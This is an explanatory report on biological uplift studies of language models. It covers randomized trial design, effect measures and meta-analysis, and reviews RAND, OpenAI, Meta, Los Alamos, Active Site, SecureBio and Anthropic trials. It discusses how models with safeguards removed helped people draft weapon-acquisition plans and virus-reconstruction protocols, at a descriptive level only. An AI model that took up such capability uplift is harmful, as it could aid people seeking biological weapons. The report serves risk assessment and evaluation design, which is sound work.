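# Combining biological uplift studies of language models into a capability trend

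## What is a biological uplift study, and why look for a trend across several?

A biological uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a biology task with a large language model than without one. Large language models are the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products. They outscore specialists on many written biology tests, which has raised the worry that someone with no laboratory training could use one to learn skills that can also be used to make a biological weapon. Developers, governments and independent research groups run uplift studies to find out how well founded this worry is. Developers also use the results when judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

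As a harmless example, suppose a researcher recruits 100 people who have never kept a garden and gives them all the same 20 questions about ailing tomato plants. The researcher randomly assigns 50 of them to use a language model as well as ordinary internet search, and the other 50, the control group, to use internet search alone. On average, the people with the model answer 12 questions correctly and the control group answers 8. The improvement, 4 questions or 20 percentage points, is the uplift. Because the assignment is random, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the control group's score estimates how well the model group would have done without it.

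Dividing 12 by 8 gives an uplift ratio of 1.5. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose this ratio as the main measure for studies of dangerous capability. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody in the control group can do the task, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they previously lacked.

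The word "uplift" implies that the model helps, but it may not. People can follow bad advice or lose time to it, and then the ratio falls below 1. For this reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". It also notes that organisations use "uplift" in incompatible ways. OpenAI, for example, rarely uses the word, and when it does, it has meant the change in performance from one model version to the next, measured without human participants. From here on, "uplift" always refers to people's performance and can be zero or negative.

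A study also needs to state what its control group may use, because uplift is always measured relative to that. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology and other fields, and heard that practice varies widely. Some researchers allow the control group only basic search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. Even a search-only rule needs some enforcement now that search engines show AI-written summaries above their results.

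### Benchmarks, written tasks and laboratory work

Benchmarks are a cheaper and far more common kind of evidence than uplift studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model, usually without human participants. For example, the biosecurity research group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which consists of practical troubleshooting questions in virology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anyone with access can run a benchmark on a new model soon after its release and compare the score with those of older models.

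A benchmark, however, tests a model without a person using it. Many uplift studies score the answers or plans that people produce. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of benchmark problems, including the VCT. Some novices had language models and others had only internet search, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so much of what the models could do was missing from the novices' answers. A model's benchmark score therefore cannot substitute for the score of a person using it, even on identical questions.

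In a wet-lab study, participants do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. Its 153 novices worked through 39 four-hour sessions without human guidance, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how many completed the core sequence of tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the gap between written tests and laboratory skill to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving a car.

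SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks real-world uplift studies above benchmarks as evidence of risk, but only when researchers choose the right number and type of participants, task difficulty, and trial length. A trial that gets these slightly wrong may miss a real effect, and readers may then take "no effect found" to mean "no risk". SecureBio considers only the Active Site trial large enough to qualify. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered uplift study costs millions. METR's figures show a less consistent gap, with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial against an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Benchmarks are also easy to repeat, which is a stronger argument for them than cost. Uplift studies provide the evidence closest to the feared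 outcome, but they are also the scarcest, so any trend built on them rests on little data.

### Trials take longer than model generations

The Active Site trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR notes that four new frontier models (the most capable of their day) were released during those eight weeks. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to two new models as they appeared, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial's paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, completed three weeks before the paper, listed an uplift result for that model.

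Studies done on paper have the same problem. Claude Opus 4 came out when Zhang and colleagues were halfway through collecting their data. They added it to the models participants could use, and 11% did. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, which is far too short for such a trial. A trial can therefore inform a release decision only if its results on older models carry over to the new one.

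Researchers also can't simply run the old trial again on the new model. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that this means recruiting a new group of people. Another observed that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would have grown used to working with language models. So if a repeat of the Active Site trial found more uplift, better models and more practised users could both be responsible. The combined change may be what matters for estimating risk, but researchers need to separate the two effects to predict the next model's effect from its capabilities.

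A reader commented under SecureBio's post that if models only ever gain in capability, an older model's positive result should also hold for its successors. A null result may not hold for later models. The Active Site trial's main result was null, so it offers some reassurance about the models of mid-2025 but less with each later release. Even a positive result gives only a lower bound for later models, and doesn't show whether uplift has since grown by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

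If uplift rose predictably with model capability, or with time, researchers could estimate a new model's uplift before anyone had tested it with people. METR proposes running new trials about every six months to check the benchmark tests that developers run on each model in between, on the condition that a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial turns out badly. Vaccaro and colleagues want to use existing trials to estimate statistically how uplift changes with benchmark scores. They would then predict each new model's uplift from its scores and keep human trials for spot checks. SecureBio hopes to do something similar with what it calls "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood markers that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection.

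A trend would help people who estimate biological risk. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Active Site describes its trial as a snapshot and a baseline for later results.

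### What it takes to combine studies

Drawing a line through several studies calls for some statistical vocabulary, and the tomato growers can supply most of it.

An effect measure is a number that expresses the difference between the groups, and the same result can be expressed in several ways. In an education experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI access answered 56.3% of questions correctly after a learning phase, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. That is also a 13% gain, or a ratio of 1.13. A third measure divides the difference by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the gardeners' scores have a standard deviation of 4 questions, their gain of 4 questions is one standard deviation. Studies can rank differently depending on the measure, because a gain of 4 questions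 is a ratio of 3 if the control group averages 2, but about 1.3 if it averages 14.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. With 50 gardeners in each group, the interval around the gain of 4 questions runs from 2.4 to 5.6. With 10 in each group, it would run from about 0.2 to 7.8, which is too wide to be much use. Zhang and colleagues found an accuracy ratio of 4.16, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. These intervals account for luck in who took part and how they scored, but not for any mismatch between the questions and the skill that people are worried about.

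The estimand is the quantity that a study estimates, defined by its task, participants, comparison, outcome and model access. For the gardeners, it is how many more of the 20 questions people who have never gardened answer correctly, on average, with an afternoon's access to a particular model and internet search than with internet search alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to write the estimand down before they collect data, so that they cannot later choose one that gives a more flattering result. Small changes in wording can change the estimand. For example, the effect of being offered a model differs from the effect of using it, because some people who are offered one will hardly use it.

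Suppose a second researcher gives the same questions to 100 experienced gardeners. The control group averages 16 and the group with the model averages 17, a gain of 1 question. If the scores vary as much as in the first study, chance alone would seldom produce a difference as large as that between a gain of 4 and a gain of 1, so the two studies very probably have different true effects. Variation between studies beyond what chance in sampling participants would produce is called heterogeneity. In this example, the gain is clearly smaller because experts have less to learn from the model. Real studies differ in many ways at once, so the cause is seldom this clear.

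A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into a weighted average, in which more precise studies count for more. The simplest version assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. For the two gardening studies, it gives an average gain of 2.5 questions with an interval of 1.4 to 3.6. The interval is fairly narrow, but the average describes neither the beginners nor the experts. The random-effects version assumes that the true effects vary around some mean. It gives each study a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the study's standard error (its margin of chance error) and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. The average is still 2.5, but the interval widens to −0.4 to 5.4. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because two studies give hardly any information about τ².

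Education researchers have enough studies to make the method worthwhile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* pools 14 earlier studies and finds a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.29. Either version of the method will average whatever numbers are entered, even if they come from tests of unrelated skills. The analyst therefore has to judge beforehand that the estimands are similar enough for their average to be meaningful, and that the available studies are not just the ones with striking results.

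Fitting a trend requires more assumptions than taking an average. We have to treat uplift as a quantity that changes with the date or capability of the model, and assume that nothing else about the studies changes at the same time. If the study of experienced gardeners had come out in 2024 and the study of beginners in 2026, a chart by date would show uplift rising from 1 question to 4, even though the models might not have improved at all.

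Whether the biological studies can support a trend line therefore depends on three questions. Do their results share a scale, so that a higher number in one study means more uplift than a lower number in another? What have previous attempts to combine them produced? And if some of the results do belong on one chart, are they numerous and precise enough to extrapolate to models that have not yet been tested with human participants?

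## Which one-off studies could supply data points?

To plot a study on a chart of uplift against time or capability, a researcher needs to know which model the participants used, how large the difference between the groups was, and how much chance could have affected it. Anthropic has repeated its trials on successive models, but the other studies are one-offs, each with its own task, participants and scoring. Some lack one of these three pieces of information. The two most recent one-offs, both published in 2026, appear to contradict each other even though their participants used models of the same generation.

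### Written plans

The earliest of these studies came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 15 teams to play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, labelled A and B. Experts then scored the plans for viability. Teams with model A did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with model B did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the plans written with a model's help had serious flaws.

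Each team produced one plan, so the sample size is the number of teams. With fifteen teams across three conditions, each condition had about five, which is only enough to detect a very large effect. The participants also used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, so the result reflects the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' knowledge. The models are identified only as "A" and "B", so readers can't look up their benchmark scores to place them on a chart by capability.

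OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some biology training, then gave some people in each group internet search alone and the rest internet search plus GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy and completeness on 10-point scales. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher than students without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

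The samples are too small to show that experts benefit more from a model than students do. If each group was split evenly and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% intervals for the accuracy gain would mostly overlap, running from about −0.2 to 2.0 for experts and from about −0.9 to 1.4 for students.

OpenAI's study used a research-only version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests than the public one. It therefore comes closer than RAND's study to measuring how much a model's knowledge helps a user, but it is weaker evidence of what the public could have obtained at the time. Dating the study by GPT-4's release in March 2023, rather than by the publication of its results, would also move its point on the trend ten months earlier.

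*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar trial by Meta. Pairs of people with low or moderate skills spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift and published no figures.

The Llama 3 trial can't be plotted without figures, and omitting it may distort the trend. If developers tend to give numbers when they find a large difference and a single sentence when they don't, the plotted results will show more uplift than the full set would. Here the omission probably flattens the trend, because Llama 3 is an early model and leaving out its result makes early uplift look higher than it was.

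### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run of a direct test of practical skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's o1, with five people in each group. The task was to modify harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. A chemical test at the end showed whether the protein was there.

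On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it, an uplift ratio of 3. However, if o1 made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put at least three of them in the o1 group about one time in four. The researchers describe the results as consistent with uplift but the study as too small to establish it.

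Participants who failed the first time could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded. That makes four of five with o1 and two of five without, but the paper reports three of five for the control group. The ratio after two attempts is either 2 or 1.3, depending on which count is right. With five people per group, one person's result can move the study from the top of a chart to the middle.

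Staff may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, because an expert helped participants who got stuck so that they could get through as much of the procedure as possible. The interface mattered too. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

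Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good test should be so hard that few or no people in the control group can complete it, because otherwise the model has little room to make a difference. They also doubt that studies of this kind can ever be large enough for conventional significance tests, and prefer detailed observations of where people get stuck. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues instead registered their main outcome in advance and recruited enough people, by their own calculation, to detect a doubling of the success rate. Their task also turned out to be so hard that hardly anyone in the control group could complete it, and the trial lost most of its statistical power as a result.

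The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone new to laboratory work who may already know a fair amount of biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, and they were then randomly assigned, 77 to the model group and 76 to the control group.

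The control group could search the internet and read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models and AI-written search summaries on the study's devices and network. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but removing them from the analysis did not change any conclusions.

The model group had the same internet access plus any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text that participants received, Gemini 2.5 33% and Claude 26%. The result therefore reflects a mix of mid-2025 models and can't be matched exactly to any single model's benchmark score.

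The trial used harmless materials to model a virology workflow in five tasks: a preparatory task, three core tasks beginning with cell culture, and a measurement task. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could make as many attempts as they liked. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from passed or failed it against fixed numerical standards. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial covers only part of what an independent novice would face.

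The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), as did five in the control group (6.6%). This gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval rules out a large benefit on this outcome, such as a fivefold increase, but is compatible with the models doubling the completion rate or considerably reducing it. The ratio would have been above 1 if one more person had succeeded with the models and one fewer without them.

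The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters had also expected higher rates than the trial produced. After the trial, the researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if they had tripled them. Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail, so when success is this rare, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the success rate.

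The individual tasks are more informative because more people passed them. Hong and colleagues give percentages for cell culture and for the full core sequence, and the other pass rates below follow from their published ratios and differences. The milestones are intermediate standards the researchers set for each task in advance.

| Task | Passed, model group | Passed, control group | Uplift ratio (95% interval) | Reached milestone, model group and control group |
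|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | – |
| First core task (cell culture) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 75% and 64% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 29% and 24% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 13% and 13% |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 18% and 9% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | – |

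In the third core task, more people in the model group passed than reached the milestone, which is possible because the two standards used different measurements. The researchers also lowered the pass mark for that task after the sessions ended, but before they knew who had used models.

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though every interval in the table includes 1. The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the model group passed that task, compared with 63% of the control group, a ratio of 1.28 with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the cell culture result for all 153 participants falls just short of significance. It is reasonable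 to believe that the models helped with cell culture, though 1.28 is only a rough estimate of how much.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with language models was ahead at every step except the final one of the second core task. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further.

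This is better evidence than the main outcome because it uses information from people who made progress without finishing. But 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the later counts, and the same people appear in all the tasks. Getting further also matters for risk only if people would eventually finish, and eight weeks was too short to establish whether they would.

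Records of how people used the models help explain the modest effect. The second core task depended on choosing exactly the right materials, and the models frequently gave wrong answers. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but got the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

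Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do for beginners and that their trial understates what more skilled users could achieve, but their data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

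This trial has several results that could serve as a single data point. The registered main outcome gives 0.79, cell culture gives 1.25, and a later analysis that pools all five tasks gives about 1.4. The registered outcome has the advantage of being chosen before anyone saw the results, but it is based on only nine successes.

### Novices answering benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, gave novices models from the same period and found a far larger effect. Their participants could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and several others. A third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants also used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, for 37.5% of tasks. The control group had ordinary internet search and was told to avoid AI-written summaries.

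The models' safeguards were on in this study, unlike in the Active Site trial, but 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from an analysis of what participants chose to write about their experience, so it includes people who never mentioned safeguards. It shows that safeguards were seldom a memorable obstacle on these questions, but asking every participant directly would have given stronger evidence.

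The abstract says novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than the control group. Read literally, that is a ratio of accuracies, which is how this report used the figure above. However, the body of the paper labels the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 as belonging to an odds ratio, and the reported accuracies of approximately 5% without models and just over 17% with them fit that label.

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, which is 18%. That is close to the reported figure, given that "about 5%" is rounded. If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, the model group would have scored about 21%. The uplift ratio in the sense used here is therefore roughly 3.5. If the control group's accuracy were exactly 5%, the interval would run from about 2.4 to 5.3. The correction is modest because accuracy was low in both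 groups, and the conclusion that models helped a great deal still holds.

The overall accuracies are harder to interpret. The control group averaged 5.1% on the VCT, 10.4% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 58.2% on a long virology exercise, so its overall accuracy of 5% is not a simple average of these scores. The paper reports the overall figures "after adjusting for variability", but its methods and results sections do not describe the statistical model used. That statistical model may estimate how a typical participant would do on a typical question, which can give a much lower figure than averaging everyone's scores.

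Two separate groups produced the data. Ten participants whom the researchers class as non-STEM, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on the coding tasks and the long virology exercise. Most of them did one task in one condition.

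Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less. But people can also carry over what they learned with a model to a later question without one, which would make the uplift look smaller. More importantly, the written results come from only ten people, and their 206 answers are much better evidence about those ten than about novices in general. An interval that treated every answer as independent would be too narrow, and we can't check whether the reported interval does this without a description of the statistical model.

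The effect varied widely between question sets. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight:

- On the VCT, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the control group, a ratio of 5.4.
- On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4%, a ratio of 4.0.
- On one of three coding tasks, they scored 77.8%, compared with 16.7%, a ratio of 4.7. On another, both groups scored zero.
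- On the long virology exercise, they scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2%, a ratio of 0.92 and not a significant difference.

The VCT ratio of 5.4, which looks like the most dramatic result, is sensitive to chance because the control group scored only 5.1%. The study used 60 VCT questions with two participants for each. If one of the two was in the control group, 5.1% is about three correct answers. Two more correct answers by luck would have lowered the ratio to 3.3, while the difference would have fallen only from about 23 percentage points to 19.

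In the virology exercise, the researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper, which probably explains the result. Participants mainly had to interpret the paper rather than find it, so the control group had less need of a model. The instructions also mistakenly omitted a required part of the task. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the overall figure, because much of the uplift on the other question sets may come from finding information quickly.

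On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. These included the VCT, where experts scored 22.2%, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where they scored 31.0%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

Novices with models also scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can work well together on open-ended questions. Another explanation is that some participants found the questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on the exam early.

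The participants in the Active Site trial and in this study had access to many of the same models, within a few months of each other. On a chart by model date, the two results, 0.79 and about 3.5, would sit almost directly above one another. Because the studies used the same generation of models, progress in AI can't explain the gap. It must come from differences in what people were doing and how the researchers measured it, along with chance, which could have had a large effect in a trial with nine successes.

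### The studies side by side

In every study below, the control group had internet access without a language model. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Study | Models and access | Participants | Task and scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND), January 2024 | Two unnamed models from 2023, public versions with refusals | 15 teams with mixed experience | Written attack plans, which experts scored for viability | No significant difference; one model slightly below the control group, the other slightly above |
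| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4, including a research-only version with fewer refusals | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers, which graders marked on 10-point scales | Accuracy gains of 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students), neither significant |
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3 | Pairs with low or moderate skills | Written plans for a chemical or biological attack, six hours | No significant uplift; no figures published |
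| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos), December 2025 | o1, text only | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | Three-day laboratory procedure, pass or fail | 3 of 5 with o1 and 1 of 5 without on the first attempt; too small for a significance test to be useful |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site), February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, pass or fail | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks; uplift ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
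| Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI and SecureBio), 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others from 2025, safeguards on | 57 novices, ten of whom answered all the written questions | Eight sets of benchmark problems, scored for accuracy | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87), an uplift ratio of about 3.5 |

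## Do one developer's repeated trials form a series?

A developer that ran the same trial on each new model would avoid the mismatches between one-off studies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to this. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. It evidently counts only recent models, since OpenAI and Meta had both published trials in 2024. Anthropic has since reported several more trials in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

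In every trial, the control group had the internet but not Claude. Anthropic says it chose this comparison because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The other participants always used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so refusals should not have affected the results much. The task, participants, time limit, scoring and thresholds each changed at least once.

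### Plans for acquiring a weapon

To test Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some were contractors from the firm Sepal and others were Anthropic employees. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Contractors averaged 24% ± 9% with the internet alone and 50% ± 21% with Claude. Employees averaged 27% ± 9% and 57% ± 20%. Both pairs of scores give an uplift ratio of about 2.1.

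One employee with Claude scored 91%, but every plan in the trials contained at least one critical failure, a mistake that would stop it from working. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 80% in the group with Claude would indicate dangerous capability. It also judged that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Sonnet 3.7 was below all these limits. It performed about as well in the trial as the model before it, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the series shows little change over its first step.

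In May 2025, Anthropic used the same kind of task to test Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The participants were contractors from Sepal and a second firm, Mercor, in groups of 8 to 10. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, compared with 63% ± 13% for the group using Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for the group using Sonnet 4. Anthropic reports ratios to the control group's average of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. However, it tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Again, every participant made critical errors.

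Anthropic kept the limits of 2.8 and 5, although a ratio of 5 is impossible when the control group averages 25%. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capability, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this step "precautionary and provisional".

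The size of the groups supports that caution. Anthropic doesn't define the "±" in these results. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes 2.8. If it is the standard error of the average, the interval runs from below 1 to above 7. Even with the narrower interval, the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the limit.

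In the same card, Anthropic also revised Sonnet 3.7's ratio from 2.1 to 1.53, using a rubric that Deloitte had updated.

### Protocols for reconstructing a virus

By November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was reporting on a different trial, in which biologists with doctoral-level training had to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. The earlier trials concerned help for people with basic technical training, while the new one concerned a higher capability threshold, for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

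Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which gave each protocol a score between 0 and 1 and counted its critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic registered in advance that either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with Claude would be "an important signal" of growing capability. It called both thresholds highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and because writing a protocol may have little to do with carrying it out.

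Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, compared with 0.498 for Opus 4 and 0.403 for Sonnet 3.7. The three groups averaged 5.8, 8.36 and 9.57 critical failures, respectively. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.97, 1.82 and 1.32 by comparing each group with the control group from its own trial. The text gives no sample sizes or intervals.

Dividing each score by its ratio gives the control group's average, which was about 0.34 for Opus 4.5, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.31 for Sonnet 3.7. The ratios are sensitive to these averages. Sonnet 3.7's ratio would have been 1.47 instead of 1.32 if it had been compared with the Opus 4 control group. Opus 4.5 would have exceeded the limit of 2 if its control group had averaged 0.333 instead of 0.339, a difference too small to be evidence about the model.

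Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, so the results are not repeat measurements under the same conditions. The extra time seems to have helped people without Claude as well, since the control group's scores rose by about a quarter, compared with about a third in the group with Claude. The ratio of the two groups' scores, which allows for the control group's improvement, rose by only 8%, while the gap between them rose by nearly half, from 22 to 33 percentage points.

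Anthropic repeated the protocol task for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, this time giving participants three days. Participants with Opus 4.6 had an average score of 0.52 and an average of 6.6 critical failures. The Opus 4.6 system card also lists Opus 4.5 at 0.61 and 5.6, but the previous card listed it at 0.668 and 5.8, and the section on the trial does not explain the change. Opus 4's figures are the same in both cards apart from rounding.

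The ratio of 1.97 is based on Opus 4.5's original score. If the control group's average stayed at 0.339, the revised score of 0.61 gives Opus 4.5 a ratio of 1.80, slightly below Opus 4's 1.82. Deloitte may also have regraded the control group, in which case the ratio could be higher or lower than 1.80. Even so, the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is smaller than the unexplained change in Opus 4.5's score.

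Anthropic also lowered its limit from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, saying that the stricter figure better represents the obstacles to turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. This fits its earlier remark that one critical failure would probably be enough to ruin a protocol. But the change came just as the results were approaching the old limit, and the text on the Opus 4.6 trial includes no ratio to compare with the earlier ones.

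A second trial in the same card tested creative biology. Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with doctorates into a group with Claude and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. The group with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group. Anthropic had required both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. The graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. This trial used a new task and rubric, so its ratio of about 2 can't be added to the protocol results as the next point after 1.97.

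### More reliance on expert judgement

Later in 2026, Anthropic reported better performance on the protocol task with Claude Mythos Preview than before. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none produced a complete protocol. That average would have counted as an important signal under the limit Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5, but it does not under the stricter limit introduced with Opus 4.6.

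In another new trial, people with doctorates in biology constructed scenarios for a biological catastrophe. No participant produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model increases the abilities of people who already have expertise but does not provide that expertise.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to work with Mythos Preview and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offers insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had chosen a median of 2 as a meaningful signal of help with known weapons. For new kinds of weapon, the signal was a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three experts.

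Anthropic calls this an uplift scale, but there was no control group. The ratings are experts' opinions of how useful the model is, and there is no way to convert a median of 2 into an uplift ratio. They may still be more informative than a trial with ten people in each group, since an expert can notice a dangerous suggestion that a rubric would miss. If Anthropic kept the scale fixed and used the same experts, successive ratings could form a series of their own.

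Anthropic also relied heavily on judgement in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. In its summary, reproduced on the page *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treats the new model as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed its threshold for new ones. It calls the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

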